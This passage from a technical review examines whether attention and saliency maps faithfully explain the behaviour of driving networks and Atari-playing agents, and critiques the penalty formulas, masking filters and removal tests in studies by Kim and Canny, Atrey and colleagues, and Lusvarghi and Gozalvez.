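The first term is the steering error, where u_t is the driver's inverse turning radius in frame t and û_t is the network's prediction. The second term, weighted by λ, is meant to encourage attention to different parts of the image. They trained networks with λ set to 0, 10 and 20, and two networks without attention. The table gives the mean absolute error on test footage, in degrees of steering angle.

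| Network | Comma.ai | HCE | Udacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attention, no LSTM | 2.54 | 1.27 | 4.12 |
| No attention, LSTM | 2.58 | 1.57 | 4.15 |
| Attention, λ = 0 | 2.52 | 1.18 | 4.15 |
| Attention, λ = 10 | 2.56 | 1.25 | 4.17 |
| Attention, λ = 20 | 2.44 | 1.20 | 4.19 |

Changing λ moved the error by at most 0.12 degrees, in no consistent direction. Kim and Canny do not report repeated training runs, so these differences may be due to chance.

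There is a more basic reason to expect no effect, which is that the penalty as printed is a constant. The attention weights in each frame sum to one, so over a clip of 20 frames they sum to 20, however the network distributes them. With 200 cells the penalty is always 200 − 20 = 180. Multiplying it by λ adds 1,800 or 3,600 to the loss, but a constant has no gradient and cannot influence training. The later conference version of the paper prints the same formula. Xu and colleagues have a square that is missing from both:

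λ Σ_i (1 − Σ_t α_t,i)²

With the square, the penalty depends on where the attention goes. It is 162 if the network spreads its attention evenly over all the cells throughout the clip, and 560 if it keeps all its attention on one cell. If the network moves all its attention to a new cell in every frame, the penalty is 180, almost as low as for an even spread. The squared version therefore mainly penalizes keeping attention in one place. That may suit captioning, where successive words describe different things. But a driving clip of 20 frames lasts about a second, and the lane lines and the car ahead barely move in the image during that time, so keeping attention on them raises the penalty.

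The missing square is probably a misprint, since Kim and Canny say that larger values of λ made the attention wider. But their evidence for this is pictures of one stretch of road, with no measurement of width. If the code did match the printed formula, the maps differed only because separate training runs give slightly different results. The squared penalty, however, seems too large for the rest of the loss. If the turning radius is in metres, a network that steered straight ahead for a whole clip on a bend with a 500-metre radius would add only 0.04 to the loss, while at λ = 10 the penalty for fixed attention is nearly 4,000 higher than for evenly spread attention. Training on that objective should make attention almost uniform, so the code may have scaled the terms in a way the paper doesn't mention.

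The study shows attention maps at three values of λ and reports error rates for control. It does not report the share of spurious blobs at each value, or which value the networks behind the 62 and 58 per cent figures used. A penalty that spreads attention would probably produce more blobs with no effect. Some later work aims for less spread. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), for example, adds a "feature diversity loss" to obtain more localised feature maps.

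Kim and Canny also conclude from the table that attention does not degrade control, so a network can provide a heat map without steering worse. But the same results weaken the case for the heat map as an explanation, by Wiegreffe and Pinter's test of whether a network needs learned attention at all. On Udacity, the LSTM network makes the same average error with and without attention, and on Comma.ai the gap is 0.06 degrees. Attention clearly improves on the LSTM alone only on HCE, where the simplest network comes close to the attention networks. A network that has attention may still rely on it, but these results give no sign that steering requires it.

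### What the filter measured

Kim and Canny describe setting a blob's attention weights to zero in their introduction, but setting its pixels to zero in their method section. They probably masked pixels in the experiments, because in the discussion of the conference version they present masking the features as an alternative that would save computation but blur object boundaries.

The windows of neighboring cells overlap heavily in this network, so zeroing the attention weights of a few cells would leave the object in the vectors of the surrounding cells. Zeroing the pixels removes the object from every vector, which makes it a better test of whether the steering depends on the object. However, a black patch on the road brings the problems with masking described earlier. The convex hull also makes the patch larger than necessary, since the hull of a curved lane line includes the road inside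 the curve.

The network's memory also makes the result harder to interpret. Kim and Canny mask each cluster in each frame, but they don't say whether the LSTM processed the earlier frames with or without the mask. If those frames were unmasked, the LSTM's memory could make up for the missing object. That would be easy here because Kim and Canny smoothed the recorded steering heavily. Each new reading counts for only 5 per cent, so the target at any moment is roughly an average over the last second.

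A larger problem is that the method section defines a blob's effect as the loss of accuracy when the blob is masked, where accuracy means closeness to what the human driver did. The network depends on a blob if masking it changes the output, whether for better or worse. Suppose the driver steers at 2 degrees and the network at 3, and masking a billboard brings the network to 2. The billboard caused the whole error, but masking it doesn't reduce accuracy, so the filter deletes it from the map, even though an engineer would especially want to see it. If masking a lane line instead takes the network from 3 degrees to 1, the steering changes by 2 degrees, but the error is 1 degree before and after, so the lane line also counts as spurious.

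Any blob that increases the error when masked does affect the steering, because the error cannot rise by more than the output changes. The blobs that the filter removes may affect it too, so 62 per cent is at best an upper limit on the share without influence. The true share could be much lower. The networks' average error on Comma.ai was about 0.5 degrees in training and 2.5 degrees in testing. When a network is already 2.5 degrees off, a small change caused by masking can easily bring its steering closer to the driver's. If half of all such changes did so, the filter would discard half of the influential blobs, and the 38 per cent that it kept would mean that 76 per cent had some influence. That is an extreme case, since cues learned from human driving should help more often than they mislead.

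Kim and Canny may in fact have used the change in output. In their introduction, they describe the filter as keeping blobs with a causal effect on the output, and in their conclusion they write that it removes features that "do not significantly affect the output".

Neither version of the paper specifies how large an effect must be to count as significant. Blacking out part of an image nearly always changes the output of a network like this at least slightly. With a threshold of a thousandth of a degree, few blobs would be spurious, and with a threshold of one degree, most probably would be. The percentages also depend on what counts as one blob. DBSCAN requires settings for how close two points must be to count as neighbours and how many neighbours make a cluster, and the paper gives neither. A dashed lane line could be one blob or five. Since the filter masks blobs one at a time, each of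 five dashes might seem dispensable even if the network steers by the whole line, because the other four would still be visible.

So the 62 and 58 per cent are hard to compare with results from any other study. They do support the weaker claim that this network can often steer without a region that is bright on its map, at least when the rest of the scene is intact. But unlike Kang and colleagues, Kim and Canny did not compare the attended regions with randomly chosen patches. If masking patches outside the attended regions also made a difference 38 per cent of the time, the attention map would not help an engineer decide where to look. Kim and Canny describe the filtered map as simpler and more accurate. It is certainly simpler, but they judge its accuracy by the same masking test that produced it.

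### A later planner whose attention missed the cause

Kim later built a model that adds explanations in words (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018), then returned to attention maps at the self-driving company Waymo. There, Kim and Bansal (2020) added attention to ChauffeurNet in *Attentional Bottleneck*. ChauffeurNet is a planner that works from a drawing of the scene instead of camera images. The drawing shows an 80 by 80 metre area from above, with lanes, traffic lights and other road users in separate layers. The planner uses it to predict the car's next ten positions.

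With ordinary soft attention, the maps highlighted nearly every object that could conceivably matter, and the predicted positions were further from the human driver's than without attention. But the 2017 steering network had lost no accuracy with attention, and *Explaining Autonomous Driving by Learning End-to-End Visual Attention* (Cultrera, Seidenari and colleagues, 2020) found that attention improved driving in a simulator. Whether attention makes a driving model less accurate seems to depend on the design.

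To remedy this, Kim and Bansal compressed the attended features of all the cells into a single vector. The vector's limited capacity means that training favours attention that selects a few important objects. Some of the scene, such as the layout of the lanes, was too detailed to compress, so they gave the planner direct access to it through a second branch. The resulting maps were much sparser, and the predictions were slightly better than those of the original ChauffeurNet. There was still some trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, since adding codes for each cell's position made the maps even sparser but the predictions a little worse.

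They measured sparseness by the entropy of the attention weights, which is low when a few cells hold most of the weight. Low entropy makes a map easier to read, but it is not evidence of faithfulness, since an attention sink that took all the weight would have the lowest possible entropy.

Kim and Bansal also changed the scene, which is much cleaner in a drawing than in a photograph because deleting a car leaves ordinary empty road rather than a black hole. When they removed the vehicles ahead, the attention shifted to a stop sign. When they changed the traffic lights from red to green, it shifted from the lights to the vehicles ahead. They take this as a sign that the model focuses on the correct cues, but the outcome they describe is a change in the attention map. The experiment shows that attention responds sensibly to the scene. To show that the driving depends on the attended objects,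 they would have had to compare the predicted positions as well.

In other examples, the map failed to show what they considered the correct cause. At some junctions, it did not highlight the lanes of oncoming traffic, even though a driver about to turn right should look both ways. They suggest that the planner may not have used information from those lanes, or may have used it without the attention map showing it.

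The latter is quite possible because information about the lanes can reach the planner through the second branch, without passing through the attention weights. Kim and Bansal themselves make a similar criticism of an earlier driving model, which attended to individual objects but also received the whole scene as an extra input. They argue that its attention may therefore not reflect what caused its behaviour.

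One could test this directly by removing the oncoming lanes, or the cars in them, from their drawings and checking whether the predicted path changes. If it does, the attention map missed a cause of the prediction; otherwise the map was right, and the planner is dangerous because it ignores what was removed. The 2017 filter could not have answered this, because it masks only regions that the attention map already highlights.

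## Atari agents whose saliency maps were tested by changing the game

An experimenter can move or delete any object in a video game and let the game redraw the screen, which is hard to do cleanly in a road photograph. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) used such edits to check what researchers had concluded from the saliency maps of agents that play Atari games. These agents learn through trial and error guided by a reward (reinforcement learning), and here the reward is the points scored. Each agent's network takes in recent screen images and outputs a preference for each possible joystick move.

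### What researchers had inferred from the maps

Atrey and colleagues first surveyed 90 papers and found, in 11 of them, 46 claims about an agent's behaviour that cited a saliency map as evidence. In all 46, researchers treated the salient area as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also inferred an explanation, such as what the agent had learned to recognise or what strategy it was following. Only 3 claims had further experimental support.

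Several claims come from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), which introduced a popular saliency map made by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time and recording the change in the agent's output. Its Pong agent often won with a "kill shot" that the built-in opponent could not return. Just before the shot, the map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle, "not even the ball". The paper inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that beats this opponent. This is a reasonable guess. Changing the opponent would test it, but Atrey and colleagues list no such experiment.

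Other claims are harder to test. One was that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. An experiment could show whether the agent shoots at divers more often than at empty water, but Atrey and colleagues doubt that anything could disprove the claim that it misunderstood the diver.

All three supported claims passed their checks. In Ms. Pac-Man, researchers added a pellet beside a path the agent seemed to have memorised, and it went past without eating the pellet. In Space Invaders, they inverted the formation of enemy ships, and the agent kept shooting from its usual side. Another group suspected that a Seaquest agent ignored its oxygen gauge, and found in further games that it mostly died of suffocation. These three successes are weak evidence about the other 43 claims, because researchers may be less likely to publish guesses that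 failed.

Saliency maps are still common in this field. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 32 works that use them, 15 of them based on attention, and notes that most of the experiments were on Atari games.

### Changing the game instead of the picture

Perturbation maps are made by changing pixels, and Atrey and colleagues object that this produces screens the game would never draw. Claims based on the maps are also about tunnels, enemies and aiming, which a change in pixels may not affect. They therefore edited the game's internal state, using a simulator called ToyBox in which every object is adjustable, and let the game draw the new screen as usual.

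They distinguish three classes of intervention. A *distortion*, such as blurring, changes the pixels but not the game state. A *semantics-preserving* intervention changes the game state but keeps the concept under study, such as replacing the whole board with its mirror image. A *fat-hand* intervention also changes the concept, usually by accident, as teleporting the player to a new position can.

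The tests rely on semantics-preserving changes to the game. If an agent has learned what a tunnel is, the saliency should follow the tunnel when it moves. But whether a change preserves a concept depends on how the concept is defined, since sliding the bricks sideways preserves "a tunnel" but not "a tunnel the ball can reach from here".

Each experiment used an agent trained with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and three kinds of saliency map: a gradient map, the blurring map, and an object map, which is made by painting over whole objects and measuring the change in output.

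### The tunnel in Breakout

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A well-known strategy is to dig a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball gets behind them and destroys many at once. The saliency map for one frame was bright around a tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them.

When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the saliency around the tunnel weakened as the tunnel moved left and strengthened as it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original saliency pattern still did not reappear. They present these results as images and curves, without a summary number.

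This result shows that the saliency map does not highlight tunnels everywhere they occur. The experiment did not measure where the agent sent the ball, so it does not establish whether the agent aims at tunnels. An agent that usually digs in the same place might aim well there but fail to recognise a tunnel elsewhere.

### The score in Amidar

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the player must cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player. Since the game is deterministic, the agent might have been using the score to track its progress along a memorised route.

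Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways. They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with a random number at similar intervals, froze it for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. They averaged results over 50 samples of the first 1,000 steps. Play suffered to different degrees, typically because the agent died early. They single out the resetting and random scores as the damaging ones. The saliency of the score stayed close to its original pattern throughout.

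For each manipulation, they correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency. With the object map, the correlation was 0.041 for the frozen score, 0.119 for the countdown, 0.142 for random numbers and 0.274 for resets. Even for resets, the change in saliency accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation in the change in reward.

Atrey and colleagues write that all but one of these correlations are statistically insignificant, but in their table only the one for the frozen score is (p = 0.20). The p-values are consistent with a calculation that treats the 1,000 steps as independent. Successive moments of a game are not independent, so the p-values are little evidence either way. Atrey and colleagues also set saliency to zero after the agent died, which is when its reward stopped growing, so some of the correlation may come from that choice.

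The experiment supports the maps in one respect: changing only the displayed score changed how the agent played, so its play depended on the score. But the maps could not show which changes to the score would matter. Hiding the score in a single frame measures how the agent responds to its absence, which may differ from how it responds to a wrong number. The memorised-route explanation also looks doubtful, because an agent that used the score to look up its moves should have played badly when the score was frozen.

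### The enemies in Amidar

Enemies near the player seemed brighter on the saliency maps than distant ones, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot and avoid nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues recorded the distance and saliency of five enemies over 1,000 frames. They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away. The table gives the correlation between distance and saliency, which should be clearly negative if nearer enemies are brighter.

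| Enemy | Object map, observed | Object map, enemy moved | Blurring map, observed | Blurring map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The −0.298 is probably a misprint for −0.030, which would fit the p-value of 0.35 printed beside it. If so, the object map showed an appreciable negative correlation for only one enemy, and none once the enemies were moved. The gradient map showed weak negative correlations in the observed frames and none under manipulation.

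The results for the blurring map are less clear. All five observed correlations are negative, so there was some basis for the impression that nearer enemies were brighter, though distance explains at most a tenth of the variation. Moving the enemies mostly removed the relation, which suggests that something else about the moments when enemies were near made them salient. But the manipulated samples were small for four of the enemies (the figures for enemy 2 imply little more than a hundred), so a weak effect of distance could have gone undetected.

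### Unfaithful maps and mistaken strategies

A saliency map can be unfaithful, or it can be faithful while people infer the wrong strategy from it. Most of the evidence from these experiments concerns the second problem. Atrey and colleagues had no independent measure of how much the agent depended on each pixel to compare the maps with, and the tunnel's brightness may have been correct in every frame. But a strategy is a pattern of behaviour across many situations, and a map of one frame gives little evidence about the others.

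According to *HackAtari* (2024), importance maps of Pong agents highlight the ball and both paddles, which leads observers to think that the agents have understood the game. But the opponent's paddle follows the ball by a fixed rule, so its height reveals the ball's height, and the agents rely on this cue. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that edits the game's memory so that the opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent. Agents play worse when the opponent is hidden or its behaviour is altered in this way. Observers had therefore misjudged what the agents used the opponent's paddle for, even though the maps correctly highlighted it.

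Blüml and colleagues extended this approach to 17 games with about 30 variations. Most of these make the game easier, for example by stopping all the cars on a road that a chicken has to cross. An agent may fail at a harder game because of the added difficulty, but that explanation is weaker when the game has become easier. Every type of agent they tested performed worse overall, although one remained above the human benchmark on average. The 128 people they tested on 15 of the games adapted far better. A drop in score shows that the agent relied on something the variation changed, but it does not show which thing if the variation changed several.

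Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an "exploratory tool", useful for suggesting hypotheses that then need to be tested by experiment. Their own experiments are a narrow basis for judging saliency maps in general, because they cover only two games and one type of agent. None of the three kinds of map they tested comes from built-in attention, although their survey includes nine claims based on maps that do. They also chose hypotheses by watching for atypical, interesting or popular behaviour, which may favour striking explanations that turn out to be false.

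### Maps made for the chosen action

In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) argue that earlier perturbation maps highlight too much because they react to changes unrelated to the chosen action. For example, if removing the queen from a chessboard makes every move equally worse, the queen affects who will win but does not explain why the program preferred one move.

Their method, SARFA, starts from the Q-value of each action, which is the reward the agent expects after taking it. A softmax turns the Q-values into shares, and Δp is the fall in the chosen action's share when a feature is removed. Removing the queen lowers all the Q-values equally, so Δp is zero. SARFA also computes the KL divergence D between the shares of the *other* actions before and after the removal, and converts it into a similarity K = 1 / (1 + D). The saliency of the feature is the harmonic mean of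 the two:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The result is high only if the removal hurts the chosen action and leaves the balance among the others roughly as it was.

This makes the map more specific, but a less direct measure of how much the chosen action depends on each part of the image. Suppose removing an enemy cuts the chosen action's share by 0.6. If the other actions keep their relative shares, S is 0.75. If their relative shares change so much that D = 9, S falls to about 0.17, even though the chosen action depends on the enemy just as much.

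Puri and colleagues tested the maps on 40 chess players, who solved 57 per cent of puzzles without a map and 72 per cent with SARFA's. With two earlier kinds of map, they solved only 41 and 25 per cent, although the paper's text describes the maps behind the 25 per cent as slightly better than none. SARFA's maps also agreed better with the pieces that three experts had marked as important. These results measure usefulness and plausibility, not faithfulness, and for Atari the paper gives only examples.

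Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, measured the faithfulness of five perturbation methods on agents for four games. In a weight-randomisation test, the blurring method's map hardly changed when they randomised the output layer's weights, apparently because the method adds up the changes for all actions. For the main test, they hid the whole screen and uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with the pixels a map ranked highest. With a good map, the agent's output for its original action should recover quickly, so the area under the recovery curve should be large.

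Huber and colleagues ran the test with black pixels and with random noise as the cover. They measured the Q-value and the advantage, which is how much better the chosen action is than the agent's other options in that situation. No method did well on all four combinations of cover and output. In Pac-Man, SARFA's maps scored 1.70 for the advantage under a black cover, while random maps scored 0.06. Under noise, SARFA's maps scored −0.74 and random maps scored −0.22. When the researchers also used noise to make SARFA's maps, the score under noise rose to 1.12, but the score under black fell to roughly the level of random maps.

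As in the braking example, a map can be faithful to one intervention, here blacking out pixels, and useless for predicting the effect of another. The distinction between the two outputs also matters for the Amidar score. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues inspected highlighted the score, while maps from the other methods regularly did. An agent can use a score to judge how well a game is going without the score affecting its next move, though Amidar's score evidently affected both the maps and the play.

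Huber and colleagues also note that Atrey and colleagues formed and checked their hypotheses by manual inspection. An automatic metric avoids this, but it requires choosing what to cover parts of the image with, and the metric alone can't justify that choice. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that the field lacks a complex, fully understood system for checking explanations. They rebuilt the Atari console so that gradients can pass through it, and their version exactly matched the original emulator's memory and screen on 64 games. Researchers could use it to test whether a gradient method recovers the console's known mechanism. Maier, Bayer and Krauss have not yet tested trained agents, and the workings of those agents' networks would still be unknown.

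### Agents with built-in attention

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) instead built attention into the agent in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*. Early layers turn the screen into a 27 by 20 grid of vectors. A recurrent network produces four queries, each of which yields a softmax attention map and a weighted sum. Image information can reach the part that chooses the action only through these four sums, whereas Kim and Bansal's driving planner let information bypass the attention. The agent's median score over the Atari games was 407 per cent of the human level, against 285 per cent for the better of two agents without attention.

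To check whether attended objects influence the action, Mott and colleagues pasted an extra fish, an enemy in Seaquest, into the screen image at a time and place where none appears in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. The fish was not part of the game and could not be destroyed, so the agent turned back and fired again. This experiment goes further than the Breakout one because it tests behaviour as well as saliency. But Mott and colleagues illustrate only one episode, and they do not report how often the agent reacted or compare the fish with a harmless object pasted in the same place.

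They also removed every attention weight below a tenth of its map's maximum, rescaled the rest and had the agent play four games. Its scores stayed about the same. The agent therefore did not need the low-weight cells, but the test does not show that it needed every remaining cell. Each cell can also contain information from neighbouring cells and earlier frames, because the layers before the attention mix information across space and include a memory.

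More specific explanations of these agents' behavior remain untested. Mott and colleagues describe "trip wires" in Space Invaders, bright spots beside the ship where a crossing bullet supposedly makes it dodge. Moving bullets to either side of such a spot would test this. The researchers caution that the maps may not fully explain how the agent decides.

### Saliency summed over objects and checked against play

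A later study offers more support for saliency maps, but for broader claims. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up saliency over whole objects and averaged it over 50 screens to profile how much each agent relied on the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the score. They trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms. Agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN ended training with about 60 per cent of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20 per cent for those trained with A2C and PPO.

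Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their points at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display and the wall, which together cover about as many pixels as the bricks, had no measurable effect on any agent. Three other saliency methods showed the same difference between the two groups of agents in how much they relied on the bricks.

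This is good evidence that the profiles reflect something real. It doesn't amount to four independent confirmations, though, because DQN and QR-DQN are closely related and some other trait they share could make them fragile. The A2C result may also help explain the unstable tunnel saliency. Atrey and colleagues used A2C too, and an agent that barely reacts to recoloured bricks may not use them much.

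In a second experiment, Beylier and colleagues trained agents on versions of Pong with two balls, then had each agent choose between the balls 100 times. The agents mostly went for the ball with more saliency, even after the balls swapped colours. Reward could explain most of this, since it shapes both saliency and choice. But in one version the second ball never earned points, yet it still had some saliency and the agents sometimes went after it. Those choices could be expected from the saliency profile but not from the rules of the game.

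## A driving planner whose attention was compared with the effect of removing objects

When a driving planner takes a list of objects as input instead of an image, an experimenter can remove a car by deleting its entry, which is as clean an edit as those in an Atari game. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez did this for every object in more than 80,000 simulated scenes and compared the effect on the planned driving with the attention each object had received. When only one object affected the plan, it usually received high attention. But so did many objects whose removal changed little, and when two objects mattered, about half of them did not receive high attention.

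### A planner that reads a list

Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022) introduced *PlanT*, a transformer that plans driving in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Each token stands for a nearby vehicle or a stretch of the route ahead. A vehicle's token starts from six numbers: its speed, two coordinates, heading, length and width. PlanT learned to predict the car's next positions by imitating a rule-based driver that has access to the simulator's internal state.

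Each vehicle has its own token, so the attention weight on a token is a weight on a vehicle. Renz and colleagues argue that these weights show which vehicles are relevant. According to Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, Renz's team checked this by having the rule-based driver control the car while considering only the vehicle with the most attention, and measuring how well it avoided collisions. Success in this test means that attention identifies vehicles a safe driver should react to, but it does not show that PlanT itself reacted to them. The test is therefore closer to a test of plausibility, with a rule-based driver in place of a human judge.

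*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) adds pedestrians, static obstacles, emergency vehicles, stop signs and traffic lights to the list and extends its range to 100 metres ahead. Another token holds a compressed drawing of the road layout. The planner outputs eight future positions a quarter of a second apart, which determine the car's speed, and 20 points a metre apart, which determine its path. The planner does not receive the car's current speed as input, because including it made the driving worse in early experiments.

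### How attention flags an object

PlanT 2.0 has eight layers with eight attention heads each, so every scene produces 64 attention matrices. Each matrix contains the weight with which an output token draws on an object's token. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez combined these weights in three ways:

- *Last* averages the heads of the final layer and ignores all earlier layers.
- *Sum*, the method Renz and colleagues had used, adds up the weights from all heads and layers.
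- *Rollout* is the technique described earlier, which multiplies the layers' matrices together.

An object's score is its total over the 22 output tokens that control the car. These are the third and fourth future positions, from which the planner derives its speed, and the 20 path points.

To decide which objects to flag as relevant, they rank the objects by score. Going down the ranking, they divide each score by the next one until a ratio exceeds a threshold β, then flag every object above that drop. For example, scores of 0.30, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.04 give ratios of 1.2, 5 and 1.25. With β = 1.1, the first ratio exceeds the threshold, so only the top object is flagged. With β = 2, the second ratio is the first to exceed it, so the top two are flagged. If all the scores are similar, no ratio exceeds a high β and nothing is flagged.

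### How removal defines relevance

For the reference, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez delete one object, run the planner again and compare the new plan with the original. They record the change in planned speed, Δv, and the average distance between corresponding points of the two paths, ADE. The object's relevance is

R = max(Δv / 2.0 m/s, ADE / 1.5 m)

and the object counts as relevant if R is greater than 1. A slow car ahead can therefore qualify either by making the planner slow down or by making it change lanes.

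The two constants are estimates of noise. PlanT 2.0's plan varies slightly with the order in which the objects are listed, although the order means nothing. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured this variation and set each constant at the 99th percentile.

### Missed objects and false flags

At every β, *Last* missed the largest share of relevant objects and had the largest share of wrong flags. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' finding that raw last-layer attention was the worst of six saliency maps. *Sum* missed the fewest relevant objects, while *Rollout* had the smallest share of wrong flags. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez break the results down by scenario only for *Sum*. The table restates their figures as error rates, in per cent. A scene counts as an intersection if the car is approaching one and is within 50 metres of its centre.

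| Scenario | Missed, one relevant object | Missed, two relevant objects | Wrong flags, one object flagged | Wrong flags, two objects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane, straight | 1.7 | none occurred | 72.1 | 74.2 |
| Multi-lane, straight | 9.5 | 51.4 | 74.9 | 81.5 |
| Single lane, intersection | 14.5 | 51.9 | 48.0 | 50.6 |
| Multi-lane, intersection | 14.7 | 52.4 | 49.1 | 52.7 |

The miss rates are for β = 1.1 and the wrong-flag rates are for β = 2.0. *Sum* does best on each measure at these settings, but no single setting achieves both results.

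The flagging rule could produce the high miss rates for two relevant objects even if attention ranked the objects perfectly. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez instead take these rates as a sign that attention fails in complex scenes. At β = 1.1, the search stops as soon as one score exceeds the next by more than a tenth, which will often happen right after the top object. A rule that flags only one object misses at least half of a relevant pair. If it flagged exactly one object in each of the multi-lane straight scenes with two relevant objects, a miss rate of 51.4 per cent would mean that the top object was relevant in 97 per cent of them. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez do not report how often the other relevant object ranked second, which would show whether the ranking or the rule caused the misses.

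The wrong flags are stronger evidence against attention. On straight single-lane roads, when *Sum* flagged one object, removing it had no effect above the threshold in 72 per cent of cases. Many of these cases are probably scenes with no relevant object, which count towards wrong flags but not towards misses. The planner must still distribute its attention in those scenes, so attention may rank the objects well without showing that none of them affects the plan.

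Lusvarghi and Gozalvez trace the errors to the planner's training. The rule-based driver it imitates adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead, so the planner learned to attend to that vehicle even when the vehicle isn't slowing the car down. This explanation closely resembles Kim and Canny's for attention on roadside bushes. As a further test, an experimenter could keep the vehicle ahead in the list but lower its speed or move it closer, and see whether the plan changes.

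A simple baseline is also missing. A rule that always flags the nearest vehicle ahead, without using attention, might do just as well on single-lane roads, so the low miss rate there is weak evidence that attention adds anything.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez also compare how sharply the two measures separate relevant from irrelevant objects. They divide each relevant object's score by the average score of the irrelevant ones, and at the 95th percentile this ratio is about ten times larger for removal than for attention. This difference is weak evidence of which objects receive the most attention, because squaring every attention score would raise the attention ratios without changing the ranking.

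### A crossing car that attention missed

In one of Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's intersection scenes, the car directly ahead is leaving the junction while another car crosses the planner's path. *Sum* flags the car ahead but not the crossing car. Deleting the car ahead changes the planned speed by less than 2 m/s and the path by less than 1.5 metres. Deleting the crossing car changes the speed by more than 2 m/s or the path by more than 1.5 metres, so attention picked out the wrong car.

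Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that a vehicle could use relevance to decide which objects to detect and track most carefully. A vehicle that used these flags would prioritize the departing car over the one it might hit.

### How far to trust the reference

The thresholds are high. A car that makes the planner slow from 10 m/s to 8.5 m/s counts as irrelevant because the change is less than 2 m/s (about 7 km/h). So does a cyclist who makes the planner shift its whole path one metre to the side. Some objects counted as wrongly flagged may therefore have a real but moderate effect, and lower thresholds would reduce the wrong-flag rate. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez report results for only one pair of thresholds.

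Lower thresholds would also let in more noise, and the present ones already let in some. If deleting an object disturbs the plan as much as reordering the list does, 1 per cent of irrelevant objects will pass the speed threshold by chance. In scenes with 20 objects, that is one false case in every five scenes. It would be better to run the planner on many random orderings, with and without the object, and compare the averages. This would reduce the noise, so the thresholds could be lowered.

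Removing one object at a time also has the redundancy problem described earlier. Suppose the planner would drive at 3 m/s behind two slow cars in the same lane. Without the nearer car it would drive at 4.5 m/s, because the other car is only a little further ahead. Without the farther car it would still drive at 3 m/s, and without either it would drive at 10 m/s. Both cars count as irrelevant, although together they cut the speed by 7 m/s. An attention score that flags the nearer car is therefore marked wrong, even though most people would call it right. Queues are common on single-lane roads, so this could account for part of the 72 per cent. Removing pairs of neighbouring vehicles would show how much, but Lusvarghi and Gozalvez do not report doing this.

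Two vehicles can both count as relevant if removing either one is enough to clear the planner's path. In another of the paper's scenes, two slow cars block both lanes ahead, and removing either would presumably open a lane. *Sum* flagged only the car in the planner's own lane.

The same problem affects whole categories of input. *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes setting the inputs of a CARLA planner to zero one at a time. Zeroing the list of obstacles did not noticeably affect the driving, and the paper concludes that the list is insignificant for the final plan. But the planner also had cameras and a laser scanner, which could detect the same obstacles. Li and colleagues had also hidden inputs at random during training, which prepares the network for zeroed inputs but also trains it to drive without any particular one.

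Deleting a vehicle rarely creates an unusual scene, since what remains is ordinary open road. The planner's input covers a single moment and does not include its own speed, so it cannot detect that its car has stopped with no vehicle ahead. Other objects are less safe to delete. Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones behind a construction sign, and the planner no longer steered around the obstacle. In training, cones had always stood behind such signs, and the planner had learned to react to the cones and ignore the sign. A removal test would correctly show that the plan depends on the cones, but the planner's behaviour without them is its response to a scene it never saw in training.

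That example also shows that an object can be dangerous without being relevant in this sense. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that once the car has turned 10 to 15 degrees to pass an obstacle, the planner abruptly predicts normal driving speed, even with oncoming traffic. The removal test may then label an oncoming car irrelevant because the planner ignores it, although an engineer needs to know about the car for that same reason.

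### Whether another score would do better

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez add up attention in a way that favours the path over the speed. In *Last* and *Sum*, the attention weights of each output token have the same total, and 20 of the 22 tokens counted are path points. The other two are speed tokens. Suppose one vehicle receives a weight of 0.30 from each speed token and 0.02 from each path token, for a score of 1.0. Another receives 0.05 and 0.06, for a score of 1.3. The second vehicle ranks higher, although the speed tokens give the first one six times as much attention. On a single-lane road, where other vehicles mainly affect speed, this could easily rank the wrong vehicle first. Comparing attention from the speed tokens with changes in speed, and attention from the path tokens with changes in path, would avoid the problem.

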